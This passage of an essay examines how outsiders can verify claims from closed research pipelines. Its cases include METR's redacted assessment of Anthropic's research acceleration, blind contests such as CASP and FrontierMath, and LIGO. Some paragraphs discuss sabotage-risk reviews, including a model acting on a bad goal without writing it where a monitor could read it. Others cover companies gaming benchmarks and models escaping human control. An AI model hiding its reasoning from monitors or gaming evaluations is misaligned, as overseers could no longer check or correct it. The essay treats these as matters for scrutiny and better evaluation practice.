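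Preregistering the experiment didn't help, because the plan bound only the researchers, not the platform. An AI company could make the same mistake without bad intent. If its engineers update the old model's standing instructions halfway through the citation experiment, the experiment no longer compares only the two training methods.

Outsiders caught the problem only because Meta had shared a second dataset for other purposes, and Meta hasn't updated that dataset since 2022. For a while, the second dataset left out about half of Meta's US users. Meta admitted this after an Italian researcher, Fabio Giglietto, noticed in 2021 that the dataset didn't match a report Meta had published.

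### Certified reproduction

Economists often work with tax files or company accounts that they can't legally publish. Some of them now have a third party rerun their analysis where the data are kept. Christophe Pérignon and colleagues described the French version in *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (2019). It relies on cascad, a certification agency that academics founded, and on CASD, a secure French data centre where approved researchers work remotely and can't download files. It goes like this:

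1. The authors do their analysis inside CASD.
2. When the paper is ready, they send cascad the manuscript, the code and instructions for running it.
3. CASD gives a cascad reviewer a copy of the authors' workspace, with the same data and software.
4. The reviewer runs the code and compares the output with the tables and figures in the paper.
5. cascad writes a report on any differences and issues a certificate, which the authors can send to a journal.

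Economics journals have made such checks fairly normal. The American Economic Association employs a data editor, whose team tries to reproduce the results of accepted papers before publication. When the data are confidential, the editor can look for someone who already has access to them and can run the code, or accept a report from an outside certifier. If nobody suitable has access, the team may only be able to inspect the code.

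Code often fails such checks in finance, as it does in psychology. For *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (2024), Pérignon and colleagues reran the code of 168 research teams that had all analysed the same raw data. They got exactly the same results only 52 percent of the time, and the teams had been overconfident about their own code.

But a certificate has the same limits as any other reproduction. Surgisphere could have received one by building a consistent fake file. The feed experiment could have too, since rerunning the code wouldn't have revealed that Facebook had changed its algorithm. The certifier also doesn't check whether the method was sensible or how many other methods the authors tried first.

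The French system works well partly because CASD, rather than the authors, holds the files. A company that owns the data would prepare the certifier's workspace itself, and could put a cleaned-up file in it instead of the raw one. Publishing a fingerprint of the raw file on the day the pipeline produces it would prevent this, provided that file had not already been falsified.

Even so, editors should ask for certificates, because a certifier could rerun the company's script on its 2,000 graded answers in minutes, and the company wouldn't have to show the answers to anyone else.

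### Access by law in the European Union

All of these arrangements need the company's consent. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is meant to remove that condition for the largest online platforms and search engines, those that about a tenth of the EU's population uses every month. Since late October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for these services' internal data.

An applicant has to satisfy a national regulator, not the company. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most cases because most of the platforms have their EU base in Ireland. Its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists the conditions in the Act and its supplementary rules. Among other things, the data must be necessary for studying a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections or the spread of illegal content. The regulator has 80 working days to check the application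 and send the company a formal request. Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* explains that the company can then ask for changes and for mediation. The company can also suggest how researchers should get the data, but the regulator decides which method they use.

On paper this is much better than independence by permission, but it had produced no data by the autumn of 2026. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). As of September 16, almost eleven months after the system opened, they hadn't approved any, according to a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

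*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected application for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on the first day, had published on Article 40, and included two people who had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, but their application failed five of seven conditions. They couldn't prove that they were university researchers because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. The regulator also wanted more information about data security, independence from commercial interests, and why they needed each kind of data for each period.

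Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, and advise others to treat an application as a legal filing by the university, involving its lawyers and security staff from the start. This is sensible but would exclude researchers whose universities can't spare such staff. Some strictness is justified, since the data may include private messages or reports of abuse, but it's harder to justify asking applicants to specify data they have never seen. The Act requires platforms to publish data catalogues to help applicants do this, but Bruns describes those published so far as highly superficial.

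If a company refuses, the European Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the Act that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) covers this case.

The law now covers one major AI product, ChatGPT, which the Commission listed as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A newly listed service has four months to comply, so the duty to share data begins around December. A researcher could try to use that duty to study how ChatGPT answers questions about an election. An experiment on an unreleased model would probably fall outside the law, because the Act covers risks from the service that people in the EU use. A journal editor deciding on a manuscript also can't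 wait a year for a regulator to act.

### Terms to insist on

For now, then, most outsiders who want a company's data will have to sign a contract. Wagner's criteria for independent research include access to raw data, a say over the order of work, the chance to learn how the platform operates, and funding that doesn't all come from the company. The failures above suggest making them more specific. A researcher whom an AI company invites to co-author its citation paper should refuse unless the contract includes these five terms:

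1. At least one outside author can run their own code on the raw data and trace a random sample back to its source. For the citation experiment, that means going from a graded answer to the log of the run that produced it.
2. The outside authors can publish whatever they find. The company may have a short, fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to remove personal information and specific trade secrets. An arbitrator chosen in advance settles disagreements, and the paper marks every removal.
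3. The company supplies a signed list of the relevant data it holds, and a dated list of every change it made to the models, instructions or graders during the study.
4. The company agrees in advance to an audit by a named third party, and confirms that its contracts with customers and suppliers allow one.
5. The company keeps the data, code and models for a fixed number of years, so that a certifier or a critic can rerun the analysis later.

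Funding is more negotiable. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that technology companies both control the data and pay for much of the research on their own products. Outside funding is clearly better, but only researchers at rich universities can easily work unpaid. If the company has to pay, it can deposit the whole sum with a university or foundation before the work starts, so it can't stop paying if it dislikes a result. It's also worth asking for a ban on company announcements before the paper appears. When Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement early, the academics in the election project objected and Meta held it back, but they had to rely on Meta's goodwill.

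Refusing a company's terms can prevent useful research. Wagner thinks the academics could not have written the election papers without Meta's cooperation, and flawed papers on that subject were probably better than none. But the Cochrane reviewers turned down Roche's secrecy agreement and, after years, got far more than the company had offered. A researcher who can't get the five terms but thinks the work is valuable can still advise the company and let it publish under its own name, acknowledging the advice and stating its limits. Readers would then know that only the company vouches for the data.

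## Sending outside evaluators into an AI company

Outsiders can act as evaluators instead of co-authoring a paper. A team from another organisation reads the company's internal records, questions its staff and publishes its own verdict. Readers then have the word of someone who has seen the evidence, even if they can't see it themselves.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published a verdict of this kind on Anthropic. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing the research. Outsiders couldn't have answered these questions on their own, because the answers depend on unreleased models and on how Anthropic works.

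### Eleven weeks of access

From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis.

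METR didn't run the unreleased models for this assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes benchmark scores for internal models but not access to the models themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR neither requested nor received that access. METR did have ten business days of access to test one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, shortly before its release (METR, 2026), but that was for a separate summary in the model's system card.

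In the acceleration assessment, METR could question Anthropic's scores but couldn't measure them again. If Anthropic had tested its newest models with more generous settings than its older ones, METR could have found out only from the records or an interview. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected.

### How much faster

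METR's main measurement uses an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At the recent rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The 95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers chance variation in the scores, assuming that METR analysed them correctly. When METR tried other reasonable analyses, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean that Anthropic had barely sped up. So a reader who sees only the confidence interval will be too sure that there was a large acceleration.

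The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The unreleased models rule out the argument that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at released models could make that argument. Adding the recent unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic told METR when each model had become available to most employees, so METR could put them all on one timeline, which an outsider who knows only the release dates can't do.

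Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It calls this estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement also draws on evidence other than the index, most of which the public can't see.

### Why the cause is harder to establish

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI added about 0.7 of that increase, and without AI the pace would now be about 1.2. METR considers this guess substantially uncertain too, and thinks other causes probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

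METR needed a series of scores to measure how fast Anthropic was progressing. To attribute that speed to AI, it also had to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI's help, because nobody can repeat the same year with the company's researchers barred from using Claude. Anthropic's headcount and computing power can also change over the same months, and either change could speed up progress.

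Even with perfect data, "80 percent" can be ambiguous. Suppose extra computing alone would have made progress 1.2 times as fast, AI alone 1.6 times as fast, and both together 1.92 times as fast, an increase of 0.92. Without the AI, the pace would be 0.72 lower, so AI seems to account for 78 percent of the increase. Without the extra computing, the pace would be 0.32 lower, so computing seems to account for 35 percent. The shares add up to 113 percent because the part of the increase that needed both is counted twice.

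Showing that staff use AI heavily also isn't enough. Anthropic stated in its August risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its main codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for them to run, so faster coding may not speed up the whole project much.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to calculate how much faster the researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of this project and hasn't seen the unredacted report. The calculation goes roughly like this:

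1. Models improve because companies use more computing to train them and because researchers find better methods. If the two used to contribute equally, and computing still grows at its old rate, doubling total progress requires methods to improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of 2 to 3.
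2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, in the sense that progress depends on the square root of each, researchers must get four to nine times as much done.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the figure to about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report that they are about twelve times as productive with internal models, which is surprisingly close to the calculated figure. But this agreement is weak evidence for either number. The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as computing, for example, tripling the speed of methods would require only about a fivefold increase in labour. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, as METR had warned Anthropic earlier in the year.

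### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the removed information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

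| METR's conclusion | What the public can see | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The index is rising 1.9 times as fast | The estimate, its interval and the results of other analyses | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models |
| Progress overall is about twice as fast | The index | Most of the other evidence |
| AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration | The guess and how uncertain METR is | METR's reasons, according to Cotra |
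| Nothing METR saw would clearly stop further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz |

Anthropic says it made the redactions because the missing information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, because a detailed account of what makes research faster would help anyone trying to speed up their own. Publishing one would also be odd for a company that is asking the industry to slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which passages Anthropic would have removed if safety had been its only concern.

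METR's overall estimate is close to the one from the public index, so the redacted evidence apparently didn't point to a very different speed. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers should therefore be much less confident about the cause than about the speed.

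Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that was unwelcome in one way, since it suggested that the company had understated its progress in August. But the conclusion may also have helped Anthropic, which makes its publication less reassuring. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast.

Evaluators don't always have to accept redactions this heavy. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the companies had removed further information important to its conclusions.

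A British House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about the redactions in the November report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later and refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

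Readers now depend on one team's reading of ambiguous evidence. Anthropic could reduce this problem without publishing its secrets by showing the full report to a second evaluator, who would publish only whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions and how strongly.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version, where, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the acceleration from one leading indicator and got 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly two than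 as less than two.

An estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but if it has a margin of error of 0.5 either way and is as likely to be too low as too high, there is about a 45 percent chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic had some reason to put the chance lower, since it thought its estimate was probably too high. Even so, the public version reported a firm "not yet" for what the private version showed was a close call.

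The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra, the company reaches it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought the company already had.

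An editor can apply the same test to any company's claim that its result is below some limit by asking for the estimate and its uncertainty. In this case, the public learned about the 1.97 only because METR had read the private version.

### What a reviewer can challenge

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic show how this kind of access can be useful. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that there was very little risk of its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging its work or anyone else's in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), after reading drafts with and without redactions, a critique by Anthropic staff, and sample data from earlier tests. METR also asked follow-up questions, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

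METR disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing the goal down where a monitor could read it. METR thought this was unlikely for Opus 4, but the possibility made Anthropic's argument less convincing. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response.

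Anthropic also asked METR to publicly assess the redactions. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether the missing parts affected any disagreement. It found the redactions small and reasonable. When METR recommended summarising some missing information about how the models differed, Anthropic added a summary. This kind of public review is a good practice for other companies to copy, because the evaluator has read the removed text and can judge the redactions in a way readers can't.

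In May 2026, METR was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in February, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support this conclusion, because the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It published one review of the original report and another that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see its criticism of the original.

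A reviewer can find bad arguments, miscounted answers and overconfident wording, but it's much harder to find evidence that the company never supplied. METR largely relied on Anthropic's documents and answers, and its staff admitted after the 2025 review that their methods wouldn't have worked against a developer that tried to game them. Anthropic's February report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR's May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, notes that METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

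The company's power over the text has also varied between reviews. For the Mythos 5.1 test, METR drafted the summary and Anthropic could edit it, but METR approved the final version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review. Anthropic removed nothing and their conclusions didn't change, but a reader would want to know about the veto.

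Anthropic announced better terms in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. Giving up the veto is an improvement, but a company that can remove most of the evidence from a report can still make it far less convincing.

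### Four levels of assurance

"Independently evaluated" can mean anything from a few days of testing to a long investigation of the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for outside audits, tries to make the differences clear with four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best that evaluators were already doing when the proposal appeared. They rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak about a particular system. The proposal recommends this as a minimum for frontier AI.
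- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risks across the whole company. The proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** require auditors to take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4, they can rule out any deception large enough to matter. Neither level is feasible yet.

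METR's acceleration assessment seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It goes beyond AAL-1 because METR spent eleven weeks examining how a company does its research, using data on staff and computing as well as models. It falls short of AAL-2 because it covered only one question rather than the company's risks as a whole, and because it relied on scores Anthropic had measured itself. METR could have reduced that reliance by running some of the benchmarks on the unreleased models.

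The levels describe how confident the evaluator can be. Someone who reads a heavily redacted report should be less confident than the evaluator, so editors shouldn't treat a high level as a substitute for seeing the evidence.

For the citation experiment, an evaluator working on the same terms as METR could interview the engineers and look for unreported training runs. It should also insist on putting 1,000 new questions of its own to each model. That would take far less work than METR's assessment, and the evaluator would not have to trust the company's answers.

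Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. An auditor's verdict would then rest on private judgement, which other people can't examine or improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes nearly the opposite view, that publishing information can't be enough because much of the relevant information is legitimately secret and needs an expert to interpret it.

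Whether outside evaluators are enough probably depends on the claim. One competent evaluator can count invented citations, and little is lost if nobody else sees the answers. But Cotra's argument applies very strongly to the claim that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, because the evidence is ambiguous enough to benefit from many people arguing over it, and Anthropic has let very few people see it.

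### Who should pay and who should choose

An evaluator that depends on a company's fees may hesitate to criticise it. METR avoids this by accepting no compensation for its assessments, although it acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

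METR refuses money but still isn't fully independent, because it needs access that the company can refuse next time. Anthropic let METR test Mythos 5.1 before release but turned down the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a motive to be agreeable.

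METR's assessment also took about 27 person-weeks for one set of questions at one company. If journals asked for a similar assessment with every finding from a closed pipeline, unpaid work couldn't meet the demand, and someone would have to pay for it.

Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays. Suppose five evaluators each have an even chance of approving a flawed finding, and they judge independently. A company that secretly hires all five and publishes only the most favourable report has a 97 percent chance of getting an approval. Undisclosed attempts with different training methods create the same problem.

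*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many contributors include three METR staff, proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also proposes a separate body to audit the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. It calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

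A journal could start by having the company pay a fixed fee into an account the journal controls, and by choosing the evaluator itself from a list. The evaluation would be registered before it began, so the company couldn't hide an unfavourable one. The evaluator would also publish the terms of its access, including any veto or redaction right, and list the requests the company refused.

### What companies have to allow

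METR's work at Anthropic depended on the company's consent, so it had the same weakness as the Meta election studies, "independence by permission". Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Despite this pledge, the company can still decide whom it admits and what they can see.

Governments can have stronger powers. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could force the company to hand over the full report. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose AI model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts. The Commission can do this when it lacks the information to judge whether a company is complying with the Act, or when it is investigating serious risks across the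 EU. A journal editor who doubts a company's research finding can't use that power, and has to make access for an evaluator a condition of publication.

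## Letting critics set the test

An editor who can't send an evaluator into a company can still test some of its claims from outside. Critics choose inputs whose correct answers the company can't know, the company runs its closed system on them, and the critics score the output. Suppose a company says its system can predict which of two new compounds will dissolve better in water. A chemist could send the company 20 pairs that nobody has measured, then measure them after receiving the predictions. Someone guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million tries, so a perfect score would be very good evidence for the claim, even though the chemist never saw the model.

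Letting critics set the test works for claims about what a system can predict or do. A good score doesn't show how the system works, what its answers cost or whether employees helped produce them.

### A blind contest for protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In the early 1990s, several groups reported that they had successfully predicted the shape from the amino acid sequence. But according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), some of them may already have known the answers. In 1994, scientists led by John Moult set up a blind contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which has run every two years since.

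CASP depends on laboratories that have just measured a protein's structure, or are about to, and will give the organisers the sequence while keeping the structure secret. Under CASP's call for the 2026 round, the structure can't appear in papers, preprints, database releases or conference materials until the predictions are in. In the 2020 round, research groups usually had three weeks for each protein and automatic servers had 72 hours, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The assessors know the groups only by number, and CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the category they assess.

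The main score, GDT, uses the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and find the percentage of these atoms that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

If the percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 85. A score near 20 is roughly random, one near 50 means the overall shape is right, and one around 90 is competitive with a laboratory measurement.

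In 2020, AlphaFold 2, from Alphabet's AI laboratory DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). Other groups' best models for the hardest targets usually scored below 60. Other groups beat AlphaFold 2 on only four targets.

These scores were so high that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the unnamed group 427 was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas's team proposed an extra test. For almost a decade, it had been unable to work out the structure of a protein from a single-celled organism. The team had X-ray data, which lack some of the information needed to reconstruct the shape, but a sufficiently accurate model can fill the gap. The answer could not have leaked because nobody knew it. The team readily solved the structure using AlphaFold 2's model.

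In November 2020, CASP's organisers recognised AlphaFold 2 as a solution to structure prediction for single proteins. DeepMind hadn't released its code, and its conference presentation gave less detail than CASP expects. The following July, DeepMind released the code and published the full method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. The delay annoyed some scientists but gave them no reason to doubt the scores.

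CASP's answers aren't perfect either. For one protein in 2020, the best predictions fitted the raw laboratory data better than the official structure did. Critics who set a test should therefore let the company appeal against an answer.

The choice of questions also matters. For 2026, CASP asked laboratories for structures that AlphaFold 3 struggles with. This is a sensible way to find out where the field is stuck, but it puts AlphaFold 3 at a disadvantage and makes the scores hard to compare with earlier ones. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories in the results announced in November.

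### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch kept almost all the problems private so that AI companies couldn't train on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 percent.

That same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January 2025, it became widely known that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and could see much of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a planned set of 50. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed only Epoch would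 use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it broke the agreement. But a company can benefit from knowing the answers without training on them, for example by testing ten versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI had done this.

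To fix the problem, Epoch created a held-out set of 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions. This was an improvement because Epoch could compare a model's score on those problems with its score on the rest. But Epoch couldn't use the set to verify the December score because, as bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform*, it wasn't ready yet. OpenAI would also still see the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

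Fifty problems are also too few to detect moderate cheating. Suppose a model's true ability is 15 percent, but knowing the answers raises its score on the other 250 problems to 25 percent. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.15 × 0.85/50) ≈ 5.7 percentage points.

The gap of 10 points is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it would often look like chance.

A test can stay fair even if a contestant helps fund it. In 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to make a one-time gift to CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, according to a news report quoted by boboviz (2025) on a forum. The gift is a conflict of interest worth disclosing, but the laboratories that measure the structures hold the answers.

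### Other ways to spoil a test

Test questions often leak onto the internet and then into training data. To check for this, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote over a thousand new school arithmetic problems that closely matched a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, though the leading models did about as well on both. A company that runs its own model can also record every question critics send it, so a second test needs new questions.

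People can help the system during the run. CASP openly allows this in one category, and DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 there rather than as an automatic server, according to *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*. The score therefore measured AlphaFold 2 and its team together. A test of the system alone needs a short deadline or an observer.

A company can also enter a special version of its model. The o3 model that OpenAI released scored about 10 percent on FrontierMath when Epoch tested it. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have given the earlier version more computing power, and that the set of problems had changed. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. That version came second, while the version Meta released to the public came 32nd. The critics should require the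 company to commit to an exact model before they send any questions.

Finally, a company may withdraw after a bad score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would typically be about two standard errors too high by chance. All entrants should agree beforehand that the organisers will publish every score.

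### The Copenhagen group and LIGO

Critics can also set a test by choosing how to analyse data that the owner has released. In September 2015, LIGO's two detectors, about 3,000 kilometres apart, recorded matching signals 6.9 milliseconds apart. LIGO concluded that they were gravitational waves from two merging black holes. That conclusion depends on the noise in one detector being unrelated to the noise in the other. LIGO put the data online, which let critics test this assumption themselves.

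Creswell, von Hausegger and colleagues at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen checked the assumption in *On the time lags of the LIGO signals* (2017). They subtracted the predicted wave from both recordings and compared what was left. If only noise remained, the two remainders should have been unrelated, but they were strongly correlated at about the same delay as the signal. The group accepted that something unusual had happened, but argued that LIGO hadn't clearly separated signal from noise.

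LIGO replied that the critics had misunderstood its public data products. *Investigating the noise residuals around the gravitational wave event GW150914* (Nielsen, Nitz and colleagues, 2018) gave a much more useful answer: the leftovers came from data behind an illustration in LIGO's paper, for which LIGO had matched the wave to the data by eye. An imperfect match leaves some of the real wave in both recordings, with the real wave's delay between them. When Nielsen and colleagues subtracted a better-fitting wave, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.37. Noise alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.37 about 40 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for the original 0.80.

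The Copenhagen group objected that the better-fitting wave assumed a black hole spinning at nearly the maximum possible speed. Jackson, Liu and Naselsky (2019), in *Noise residuals for GW150914 using maximum likelihood and numerical relativity templates*, also found that matching the wave to the data differently restored about 60 percent of the correlation. The spin isn't a strong reason to doubt the detection, because most of the waves from the same search had low spins and fitted the data almost as well. Their point about matching is fairer, since the size of the leftover correlation clearly depends on how the wave is subtracted.

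LIGO's analysts shifted one detector's recording in time, so that any match between the detectors had to be a coincidence, and repeated this millions of times to see how often noise produced a match as good as the one they had reported. Their claim rested on this test, not on the data left over after subtracting the signal. The test is strong evidence against coincidence, but shifting would also break up any noise the detectors really shared, so the Copenhagen group was right to look for shared noise.

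Better evidence came in August 2017, when LIGO and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, detected two merging neutron stars and told astronomers roughly where to look. Telescopes found a new source of light there, and a satellite had independently recorded gamma rays 1.7 seconds after the merger. Shared noise in LIGO's detectors can't explain these matching observations.

Outsiders still use LIGO's data, but their tests can have problems too. Ulhoa, Carneiro and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-detector correlations in LIGO-Virgo strain*, made 27 comparisons between detectors around nine events. They compared each correlation with those in 200 nearby stretches of data. Seven were stronger than all 200, but none passed a correction for the number of comparisons. None could have passed, as they acknowledge, because 200 stretches can't give a p-value below 1/201 (about 0.005), and the correction required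 0.05/27 (about 0.002). They would have needed at least 539 stretches.

### Google's chip layouts

In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. They reported that their AI system could arrange a chip's large components in under six hours, with layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. They tested it mainly on Google's own AI chips, whose designs are secret. Google released code in January 2022, but not those designs or the model it had trained on them.

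Critics, including some of Google's own engineers, argued that the paper had compared the system with weak alternatives. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, including Andrew Kahng, tested Google's code on public designs after reverse-engineering some missing parts. Commercial software and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, generally did better than Google's method. The researchers also found that Google's code used starting positions computed by a commercial tool, which the paper hadn't mentioned.

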